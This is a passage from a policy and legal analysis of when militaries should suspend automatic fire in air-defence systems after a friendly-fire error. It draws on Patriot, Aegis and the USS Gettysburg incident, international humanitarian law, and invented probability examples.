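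The fallback mode needs a rule for targets that the weapon would have fired on automatically. Usually the rule is that a human must approve each shot, but this works only if the crew has the time, people and practice to do so. Otherwise, the weapon in effect does not fire.

The trigger is the event that starts a suspension. It could be a confirmed hit on the wrong target, a near miss, or a loss that nobody can explain. Requiring a known cause would make a suspension nearly useless, since the cause of the Kuwait losses is still not public. If an unexplained loss is enough, commanders will sometimes suspend the wrong weapon, and they will need a quick way to clear it.

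The order must also name who can impose the suspension and who can lift it. These may be different people. For example, a battery commander might be allowed to stop automatic fire immediately but need a regional commander's approval to restore it. The end condition could be a date, a finding about the cause, or a tested repair. Without an end condition, the suspension may lapse when people stop paying attention to it, or last so long that it becomes a ban nobody decided to impose.

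### The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The laws of war already contain a duty to suspend, but it applies to a single attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. They must do the same if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

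More than 170 states, including Britain and Kuwait, have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to those three, and *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) holds that most of the protocol's rules on conducting attacks are customary law. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, but words it as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it.

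Within a state's forces, the duty also applies to people below the commander. The treaty addresses other precautions to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", but article 57(2)(b) names no one. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol therefore applies the rule to those who carry out an attack as well. A Patriot operator who sees that the target is an airliner and has a working abort control must use it.

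The rule has two limits in air defence. First, the treaty counts defensive fire as an attack, but most of its detailed precautions concern harm to civilians on the ground. For fighting in the air, article 57(4) separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Second, the rule exists to protect civilians. Lawyers do not generally treat friendly fire on a military jet as a breach of the rules on attacks, which concern violence against an adversary. The law would have required a crew to abort a missile heading for flight 752 once the mistake became apparent, but it gave the pilots of the Tornado much less protection.

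Lawyers disagree about whether article 57(2)(b) requires a person who can intervene after launch. Some say it does, because a duty to cancel means nothing if nobody can cancel. *Reentering the Loop*, a Lieber Institute piece by law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp, reports that some states and the Red Cross take a broader position. They hold that the law requires human input into lethal decisions, which for autonomous weapons using AI means at least a person on the loop. Opponents reply that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a human to do it.

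The wording of article 57(2)(b) partly supports the opponents. The duty arises only if something "becomes apparent", and the treaty does not require every weapon to carry the means of finding out. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and states have not treated shells as unlawful for that reason. Schmitt and Thurnher add that weapons that depend on a link to an operator stop working when an enemy cuts it. A strict requirement for human intervention would let an enemy disable such weapons by jamming.

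The comparison with shells becomes weaker the longer a weapon searches. A shell lands within a minute or two of someone choosing where to aim it, and little can change on the ground in that time. A loitering munition may circle for hours, during which a convoy of refugees could move into its search area. If nobody can call it back, the attacker has to be confident before launch that no civilians will enter the area, which may be possible over open sea and almost impossible near a town. The best reading of the treaty is that it does not require every weapon to have a recall function, but that an attacker using a weapon without one has a much heavier duty of precaution before launch.

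Software can by itself prevent the harm that the rule exists to prevent, as when a missile recognises a hospital and steers away, but it acts only on what its designers taught it to recognise. Jensen and Sharp give the example of the Soviet officer who declined to report an incoming nuclear strike, even though his computers rated the warning as highly reliable, because he took account of things that the computers did not. Whatever the law turns out to require, they want commanders to be able to re-enter the loop, or at least to turn a weapon off. They argue that a commander who can do neither cannot fairly bear responsibility for a weapon that goes wrong.

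The Lieber Institute post also proposes holding people responsible for an unjustified intervention that makes matters worse. This is in tension with its point that people already hesitate to overrule a machine with a good record, because an officer who fears punishment for wrongly stopping a weapon has one more reason to let it fire. The post exempts interventions that were justifiable at the time, whatever their results, but the officer has to trust that a later inquiry will agree.

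### From one attack to a faulty system

Article 57(2)(b) does not, on its own, oblige a commander to suspend automatic fire after an error. Once a missile has hit an airliner, that attack can no longer be cancelled, and the next attack has not begun.

The answer changes if an attack can include many shots. Suppose a crew switches on automatic fire at 21:00 for the whole night, and at 21:10 the system nearly launches at an airliner that it has labelled a cruise missile. The duty to suspend applies directly only if the night's firing is a single attack, rather than a separate attack for each engagement, because only then has it become apparent partway through the attack that some of its targets may be civilian. Most lawyers would probably find a whole night too long for one attack. But a commander who claims that a human decided on every shot, because the decision at 21:00 covered them all,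 is treating the night's firing as a single attack and has to accept the duty to suspend it.

The duty to take feasible precautions provides a firmer basis, because it applies separately to each attack. Article 57(2)(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Many states take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. Whether a weapon fires automatically or waits for approval is part of the method of attack.

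Before the near miss, the commander might reasonably have relied on the software's labels. Afterwards, the commander knew that the software could mistake an airliner for a cruise missile. If a crew has three minutes to check a slow, distant track against the civilian flight schedule, firing on the label alone is hard to describe as doing everything feasible. The commander had the same duty after 21:10, but the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, and that information had changed.

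This argument supports a partial suspension better than a complete one. When a ballistic missile is two minutes from a city, human approval of every shot may not be feasible, and civilians would also die if the system failed to fire. A commander could lawfully leave automatic fire on for steeply descending tracks at great height and require approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. The commander would need some evidence that the fault does not affect the steeply descending tracks.

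An error against a friendly military jet can matter legally for the same reason. The jet has little protection under these rules, but a system that mistakes a descending fighter for a missile might also mistake a descending airliner for one. If civilian aircraft fly within range, the error is evidence of a risk to civilians, and a commander who ignores it takes fewer precautions than the situation allows. If there is no civilian traffic, the reason to suspend automatic fire is to protect one's own pilots, which is a matter of military judgement.

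Weapons review is a weaker basis for a suspension. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. States conduct these reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon, and the reviews concern its normal and expected use. One wrong shot does not show that a weapon is unlawful by nature, and the article does not expressly require a state to repeat the review when a weapon in service goes wrong.

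An error may disprove an assumption on which a reviewer approved a weapon, for instance that its software can tell airliners from cruise missiles. The state then has good reason to reopen the review, even if no rule explicitly requires it. Repairs may also call for review. The Red Cross's guide to weapons reviews extends them to existing weapons when a state's modifications alter their function, and new rules for classifying targets could well qualify. A correction that takes a programmer a week may then need testing and legal review before a commander can safely restore automatic fire.

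## Why one error may mean that more will follow

A wrong shot gives a commander a reason to change how a weapon operates only if it is evidence about the shots to come. The argument for suspending automatic fire after an error has five premises:

1. An error is evidence of a fault that will recur.
2. Identical systems share the fault.
3. Further wrong shots may come faster than people can stop them.
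4. The force has a tolerable fallback mode.
5. The pause yields information that improves the next decision.

The first three concern the danger of leaving automatic fire on. Even if all three are true, suspending automatic fire can still be a mistake, because the defender may have no good way to fight without it or may learn nothing during the pause.

### How much one error proves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system that works properly fires on one friendly track in 1,000, and a faulty system fires on one in 50. Before the battle, a commander puts the chance that the system is faulty at 5%. The system then handles 39 friendly tracks correctly and fires on the 40th.

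A faulty system would produce that record with probability 0.98³⁹ × 0.02, or about 0.0091, and a sound system with probability 0.999³⁹ × 0.001, or about 0.00096. A faulty system is therefore about 9.5 times as likely to produce it. The odds of a fault were 5 to 95 beforehand, and multiplying by 9.5 makes them about 47 to 95, or a chance of about 33%.

The system still probably has no fault, but the commander should now expect about 0.73 wrong shots in the next 100 friendly tracks, compared with about 0.20 before the battle. Roughly nine tenths of the new figure comes from the one-in-three chance of a fault. If 0.73 wrong shots is too many for the protection automatic fire provides, a commander can reasonably suspend automatic fire while believing that the system probably has no fault.

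One error is weaker evidence that more will follow if testing had made a fault less likely before the battle, or if the system had handled many friendly tracks before its first error.

| Chance of a fault beforehand | Track on which the first error comes | Chance of a fault afterwards | Wrong shots expected in the next 100 friendly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40th | 33% | 0.73 |
| 0.5% | 40th | 4.5% | 0.19 |
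| 5% | 157th | 5% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 400th | 0.05% | 0.10 |

If the first error comes on the 157th track, the commander has as much reason to suspect a faulty system as he had at the start, because the long clean record offsets the evidence from the error. If it comes as late as the 400th, the system is almost certainly sound and the error was bad luck, since a faulty system would very probably have fired wrongly long before.

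A clean record is evidence against a fault only if the earlier tracks would have exposed it. Four hundred airliners cruising at a steady height do not test how the software treats a fighter that descends to land with a failed transponder. A software update or a move to a new region can also make much of the old record irrelevant.

Patriot had a flawed record in its 19 years of service before it shot down the Tornado. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests, and calls the 2003 shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen". Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Before the war began, a commander who knew this history should have put the probability of a fault well above 5%.

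How strongly one error suggests a fault also depends on the size of the force. Scharre points out that policymakers might consider a weapon fairly safe if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft, yet it could hit hundreds over millions of encounters. In a large enough force, even sound systems will sometimes fire wrongly, so one wrong shot somewhere is weak evidence of a fault.

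A single error is weaker evidence of a fault if identical systems share their faults. Suppose ten identical batteries have each handled 40 friendly tracks and made one error between them. If any fault would be present in all ten, then all 400 tracks count as evidence, and the chance of a fault is 0.05% instead of 33%. A shared fault is more dangerous, but it is also harder to infer from a single error. The inference is strong again if the other batteries had not faced the same conditions, for example because no friendly aircraft had been landing near them.

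Some causes are also more likely to recur than others. Scharre thinks the cause of Patriot's F/A-18 shootdown was rare enough that it probably would not have recurred, but that the Tornado's combination of a wrong label and a failed IFF reply could well have happened again. He is probably right about the Tornado, but his view of the F/A-18 is harder to accept because Riggs had reported false missile tracks appearing repeatedly before the invasion. If a false track drew the interceptors towards the F/A-18, as Scharre and Hawley believe, the rare event was the jet's presence in their path.

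### Faults that identical systems share

Machines that run the same software share its errors. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. As they crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. All eight failed because they ran the same code and met the same condition. Regulators followed similar reasoning when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide in 2019 after two crashes.

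For this reason, Scharre wants armed forces to consider the damage all their weapons of one type could do if they failed together, as well as the damage one could do alone. An enemy has a particular incentive to look for shared flaws, because a trick that makes one battery fire at friendly aircraft will probably work on the others, at least until someone corrects the software.

Batteries with the same software can still behave differently. Patriot's broad classification criteria were a fault the batteries shared, but they led to the loss of the Tornado only in combination with local conditions, such as the battery's isolation and its position near an air base.

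A commander who knew those conditions could restrict only the batteries near airfields. Until the commander knows them, it is safer to assume that other batteries share a software fault.

### How many wrong shots come before people regain control

Scharre compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that need approval for each target. His main measure is damage potential, the harm that a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, its rate of fire, how much ammunition it carries, the size of the area it can reach, its surroundings, and how long someone takes to intervene. He claims that a machine could make fewer mistakes than people and still be more dangerous, because each failure might lead to many wrong shots.

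He illustrates this with weapons that attack radars, supposing that they all use the same seeker with the same flaw:

- HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The flaw can cost at most one wrong target per missile, and the operator can decide not to fire another.
- Harpy, the loitering munition, can also hit only one target, but it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It has more chances to find a wrong target, and operators may be unable to recall those already in the air.
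- A hypothetical drone that attacks radars without approval could carry several missiles, and it could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out.
- The same drone with a person approving each target could still make a first mistake, but the person might notice it and refuse the second.

The number of wrong shots is roughly the rate at which they occur multiplied by the time before someone stops the weapon. It cannot exceed the number of missiles ready to fire, and it will rarely be much larger than the number of friendly or civilian objects in range. For example, a hypothetical battery that fired wrongly every ten seconds for three minutes would fire 18 times. With only 16 missiles ready, it would fire at most 16 times, and with only four friendly aircraft in range, it would probably stop at about four.

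In air defence, the number of friendly aircraft in range is often the tightest limit on how many a system can shoot down by mistake. Scharre's worst case, mass fratricide, is therefore more plausible for armed drones over a front full of vehicles than for a Patriot battery. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 came ten days apart, which gave commanders ample time to intervene, although the standby order they chose failed. But the second incident could easily have destroyed two jets, because a second F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on another battery's screen.

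Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker in a stock market, which halts trading when prices fall too quickly. US regulators pursued these breakers after 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes and automated trading programs made the fall worse. Approval separates each engagement from the next, which gives people a chance to react before a failure repeats.

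Suspending fire after an error is harder to trigger than a market's circuit breaker, which responds to a price that everyone can measure. An operator has to realise that the last shot was wrong. When a missile destroys a distant aircraft, the track disappears from the screen whether or not the aircraft was a threat. Scharre notes that Patriot has no sensors that could detect that it has shot down a friendly aircraft. Hawley doubts that even the crew who shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain what they had hit. The delay that matters therefore begins with the first wrong shot and may last until a pilot complains by radio or fails to return.

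### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, one about a minute after the other. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser coordinated air defence for the warships accompanying the carrier. The group had launched strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and then come under attack from Houthi drones and cruise missiles.

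The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and told his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the missile's motor burned out and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before falling into the sea. AP reported instead that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, which would mean that someone aboard had recognised the mistake. The aircrew's account is more detailed and contains no sign of this.

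Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

People made the decisions to fire. The Navy's investigation held the cruiser's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, responsible for them, but it also described a long series of failures that left him and his crew with a false picture:

- Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening.
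- The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. The people on watch did not know that it was not working.
- A radar aircraft overhead had a fault in its radar.
- The cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.
- The watch was changing in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs a battle.
- The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes. Some of its crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

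The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) explains that these failures made the jets appear on the ship's screens as "unknown". The crew themselves then classified the unknown tracks as enemy, mistaking the jets for cruise missiles. The blog Station HYPO, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, states that the ship's missile system will not fire at a track with a positive Mode 5 reply. If so, this automatic safeguard could not protect the jets once the IFF equipment had failed, and the crew had to judge the tracks without knowing that the safeguard was missing.

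The officers with the carrier did not stop the shooting either. At 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what people had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible for the group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and by then both missiles had long since reached or passed their targets.

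The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It found that he had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him correct this, and that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that, according to the investigation, the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises poor joint training, weak cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the duty of subordinates to speak up when a superior seems to be wrong.

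The case supports the claim that a second wrong shot can come before people react to the first. But people decided on each shot, so the case also weakens Scharre's idea of approval as a circuit breaker. Both approvals rested on the same false picture, and a minute was too short for anyone to correct it.

Automatic fire might have been better or worse, depending on how the crew had set Aegis. It could have fired at all three jets if set to engage unknown tracks that flew like cruise missiles, but might have fired at none of them if set to engage only tracks already labelled hostile.

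The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships. A Navy officer quoted by TWZ called it "not just a cruiser issue" but "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. So a commander who guessed that night that other ships might have the same fault would have been right. Suspending automatic fire would have done little to address the fault, because the ship's captain was already making the decisions. Warning every ship that its IFF might be failing would have been more useful. Investigators found that some of the aircrew described the incident to squadron mates because they saw nobody acting to prevent another.

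### Normal accidents

In the 1980s, the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory that helps to explain how so many failures can coincide. It concerns systems whose parts interact in complex ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads quickly to the next and people have little chance to step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable over a long enough time, and called them normal accidents.

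His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, and pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its indicator failed too, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping.

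All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Each failure was simple and preventable by itself. Perrow argued that nobody could have listed in advance all the ways such small failures might combine.

The Gettysburg incident was complex in Perrow's sense, since a helicopter landing and a change of watch have no obvious connection with a faulty IFF system. It fits tight coupling less well, because investigators thought people had time to prevent it. Scharre also counts the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. He describes automatic identification, IFF and the person who approved the shot as three independent safeguards that failed together in the Tornado case. But the person depended on the other two safeguards, because the crew had little other information.

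One error is a reason to expect more, even if it was the kind of accident that normal accident theory describes, in which, say, five unrelated failures coincided. That exact combination may never happen again, but after an accident it is more likely that one of the safeguards was already broken, and it will stay broken until someone finds it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong shot requires three independent safeguards to fail, and that each fails once in 100 encounters. All three will fail together once in a million encounters. If one has been broken for weeks without anyone knowing, the other two will fail together, and allow a wrong shot, once in 10,000 encounters. The Gettysburg's IFF system had been in a similar condition.

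The theory also makes it harder to justify ending a suspension. Repairing the broken safeguard prevents one combination of failures but leaves all the other possible combinations that nobody has thought of. Perrow thought people must either accept the risks of the most dangerous systems, shut those systems down or redesign them radically. Taken strictly, his view supports permanent limits on automatic fire more than a temporary halt after an error.

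Some organisations have had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After losing the USS Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre takes this as proof that discipline can greatly reduce accidents, but doubts that armed forces could apply it to every autonomous weapon in every service and country. The case of the Gettysburg gives his doubt some support, because its strike group cut its joint training at sea from a planned ten days to two when there were too few refuelling ships.

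### The objection that people share faults too

Scharre argues that identical machines make identical mistakes, while people in the same situation may reach different conclusions. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake, so a force that relies on human decisions has some natural protection against mass failure.

But soldiers do not decide independently, because they attend the same schools, follow the same manuals and hear the same warnings from their commanders. Hawley describes a command climate that reinforced the Patriot crews' training and their mistaken belief in the system's reliability. An Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If most crews had learned to trust the label, most would probably have approved the shot at the Tornado. *AI Safety and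 Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot and Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies and procedures affect automation bias.

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy also treated the human faults as ones that other crews might share. It introduced 15 training initiatives across the fleet, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of units. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including an overreliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Anyone who trusted the same displays could have made the same mistake.

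The objection shows that people's responses can vary a lot or only a little. Suppose the software mislabels five friendly jets, each approaching a different battery. In automatic mode, all five batteries fire. If crews must approve each shot, and their training leads them to accept a wrong label four times in five, one jet survives on average, and there is still about a one in three chance that crews will fire at all five. Human approval barely helps a single jet that has to fly past all five batteries, since the chance that every crew refuses to fire is about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are also invented, and they treat the crews as independent, which favors Scharre's side of the argument.

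Requiring approval protects friendly aircraft only to the extent that training and information make crews willing to doubt the system's label. The officers who held their fire at the second F/A-18 in 2003 were willing to doubt it. They had much the same training as the others, but more time.

People can also change their behaviour quickly, an advantage that Scharre's contrast does not quite capture. A commander can tell every crew by radio to check a track's speed before firing, and some will start doing so at once. Software goes on making the same mistake until someone changes its settings or installs a correction. The officers involved in the loss of the F/A-18 had stopped trusting Patriot by the next day and did not fire at 15 supposed missiles, but they would have distrusted reports of 15 real ones just as much.

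## What a defender loses when automatic fire is suspended

Suspending automatic fire protects friendly aircraft, but the enemy keeps firing missiles. A commander needs a tolerable way to fight until it resumes, usually with a person approving each shot. Approval may be too slow, crews may be out of practice at it, and people may lose track of which mode a weapon is in. An enemy who knows how the force reacts to errors may also try to cause one.

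### The break-even calculation

After one error, the commander in the invented example expects 0.73 wrong shots in the next 100 friendly tracks if the system stays automatic. Suppose requiring human approval would cut this to 0.10, and each wrong shot kills a crew of two. Suspending automatic fire then saves 0.63 × 2, or 1.26 lives on average.

Suppose also that suspension raises each enemy missile's chance of getting through by 0.3, and that each one that does kills 20 people. Suspension then leads to 0.3 × 20, or six, more deaths on average for every missile the enemy fires. It leads to more deaths than it prevents if the commander expects more than 1.26 ÷ 6, or about 0.21, missiles in the time it takes 100 friendly tracks to pass. On these numbers, a one in four chance of a single missile in that time is enough to justify leaving automatic fire on.

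The answer depends heavily on the figure of 20 deaths, and real attacks have killed very different numbers of people. In 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the American frigate USS Stark, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. A letter from Senator Baldwin's office (2026) describes an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. Deaths per missile were much lower in Israel. Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026) reports that Iran fired 650 medium-range missiles at Israel and that defenders intercepted almost 90% of them. About 66 hit civilian targets, killing 24 people. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, one missile got through and killed nobody.

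The table changes only the number of deaths and keeps the example's other assumptions.

| Attack | Deaths per weapon that got through | Expected missiles above which suspension costs more lives |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20 | 0.21 |
| USS Stark, 1987 | 18.5 | 0.23 |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Israel, 2026 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | 0 | No limit |

The Stark and Port Shuaiba attacks were unusually deadly, so they are a poor guide to the average. The Israeli figure is an average over a whole campaign, but Israel has many shelters, and 22 of the 24 people who died were outside them. CBS News describes the Port Shuaiba site as thinly fortified. Shelters make it easier to suspend automatic fire, because a missile that gets through does less harm.

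The number of lives saved by suspension also depends on the type of friendly aircraft at risk. If the system is likely to mistake airliners with 150 people aboard for missiles, suspension saves about 95 lives instead of 1.26. Even at 20 deaths per missile, suspension would then do more harm than good only if the commander expected about 16 or more missiles.

The 2003 Iraq campaign allows a rough check. Requiring approval from the first day might have saved Lieutenant White in the F/A-18, but probably not the Tornado's crew, since people very probably approved that shot. If approval had let through 30% of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot destroyed, 2.7 more would have landed. The policy would then have caused more deaths than it prevented if those missiles had killed more than about 0.37 people each. That is almost exactly the Israeli average, so the choice was close to even, counting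 deaths alone.

Suspending automatic fire and continuing it can both cause losses other than deaths. A missile that destroys an early warning radar makes later missiles harder to stop, and Iran hit several such radars in 2026. Wrong shots also weaken the defence by wasting interceptors. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that defenders of the Gulf states used at least 2,400 interceptors in the first month of the war. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* cites an estimate that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell from 2,330 before the war to about 800 by late July.

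### Missiles that arrive before anyone approves the shot

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. Two US Patriot batteries, with about 44 soldiers between them, defended it alongside Qatari crews. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said afterwards that the lieutenant in charge could expect about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail" (Altman 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*).

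The US military first announced that its forces had defeated Iran's June missile attack on a US air base in Qatar. President Trump said that the defenders let one missile go because it threatened nothing. In July the Pentagon acknowledged that one missile had hit the base, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports. Satellite images suggested that it had destroyed a dome housing a $15 million communications terminal.

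Caine spoke of people making complex decisions within seconds, but that doesn't show whether the batteries were in automatic mode. We can still use the raid to estimate what approval would have involved. Bertuccelli estimates that loading data into an interceptor takes about 20 seconds, which leaves 100 of the 120 seconds for checks. At ten seconds per check, one operator could approve shots at ten of the 14 missiles, leaving four without a shot fired at them. That adds about 0.3 to each missile's chance of getting through, as in the example. Two operators sharing the work could check all 14 in 70 seconds.

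Two operators might not be enough. A Patriot officer quoted by AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, said operators have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage. At ten seconds per check, each operator could handle three missiles in that time, so 14 missiles would need five operators.

Iran launched far larger attacks in 2026. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 339 missiles and 867 drones against the Gulf states on 1 March, and 190 to 392 weapons a day over the next week. Whether a crew can approve each shot depends more on how many weapons reach its battery at once than on the daily total. According to Breaking Defense, Iran stopped launching large numbers of missiles at once after the first two days. A crew that could not have approved every shot on 1 March might have managed a week later, although the war was still intense.

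Drones usually leave defenders more time than ballistic missiles do. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) says that defenders usually make all their decisions about a drone, from finding it to checking whether they have destroyed it, within minutes. A large attack can still use up that time. Russia said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in the attack it reported on 16 November 2026. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 had flown towards the Moscow region and that defenders had shot down 191 as they approached the city (Associated Press, *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones*, 2026).

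If each check takes ten seconds, one operator would need 32 minutes to check 191 drones, and ten operators would need a little over three. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 30 km, so ten operators could check all 191 in time even if they came at once. A jet-powered drone at 500 km/h covers the same distance in less than four minutes, which leaves almost no margin. On 7 November, 137 of the 172 drones that Russia sent against Ukraine were jet-powered, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with missiles and 172 drones* (2026).

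Defenders can reduce the number of approvals they need. David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, says in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that "we're not defending dirt", meaning that crews let a missile fall if it is heading for empty desert. One approval can also cover all the interceptors fired at a missile, and Shank thinks crews at Al Udeid fired two to four at each. He describes a human decision maker directing a lower unit to engage a specific target, so approval is evidently a familiar procedure in American missile defence. But he was explaining what investigators look at after a failure, and did not say that crews approve every shot in a heavy raid.

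Approval is faster if a battery's own crew can give it than if the crew must ask the Air Force, as Patriot crews had to after the second shootdown of 2003. But according to U.S. Air Force doctrine, a unit's right of self-defence might not extend to defending others. A crew could therefore have a clear right to shoot at a missile heading for its own battery but still need permission to shoot at one heading for a city.

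### Crews out of practice and changes of mode

A crew that is out of practice after months of automatic fire might make 0.40 wrong shots per 100 friendly tracks under human approval, instead of 0.10. Suspension would then save 0.66 lives instead of 1.26, and the break-even point in the example would fall from 0.21 missiles to 0.11.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend simulated emergencies to keep operators alert, and prefer approval to veto except when there is almost no time. Shank credits decades of rehearsal for the performance of American crews in 2026. But rehearsing against Iranian missiles does not teach a crew to refuse a shot at a mislabelled friendly jet, so exercises need to include some wrong labels. Exercises also take time, and the US Army has only 17 Patriot battalions,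 many of them deployed. A battery could get some of this practice on duty by using approval on quiet nights, when a slow decision would do little harm.

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

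The formal investigation, available from the U.S. Navy (2018), found that the gun was still on standby. It also found that the officer in charge of the watch hardly considered that the Iraqi jet might attack, nobody was at the weapons control console when the jet began its attack run, and the technician assigned to the gun had left the room. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the investigators as saying the ship's weapons could have defended it "if properly employed". Keeping the gun out of automatic mode was not a reasonable precaution on the Stark, because it required people to be watching and ready to act.

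A commander may not know that someone has changed the mode. On 14 July 2006 a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli warship Hanit off Lebanon and killed four sailors. Greenberg's *Inquiry* reports that the navy at first said it had left the ship's automatic interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were nearby. Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that a later investigation found an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the attack without telling the commander. The head of the navy thought the missile would have hit anyway, because two other ships had mistaken it for an Israeli aircraft. Switching off the defences may therefore not have caused the deaths, but the commander was wrong about how his ship would respond to an attack.

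Cowen and Williams want automation to step down gradually when it has problems, with clear warnings to the operator, instead of failing suddenly. That approach suits a system that is losing sensor data better than it suits a suspension, because each intermediate setting gives a crew more chances to confuse one setting with another. A single change, made between raids where possible, is easier to follow, especially if every crew confirms it by radio and every display shows whether the weapon will fire if nobody acts.

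### Enemies who provoke errors

Late on 25 March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, fired at machine-gun bullets. Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise, and the system misidentified some of the gunfire as rockets heading towards an Israeli village. The launches set off sirens that sent tens of thousands of people into shelters, according to BICOM, a British organisation that publishes briefings on Israel. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions.

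*IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that the battery fired ten interceptors, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports about 20. At about $50,000 each, they cost between $500,000 and $1 million.
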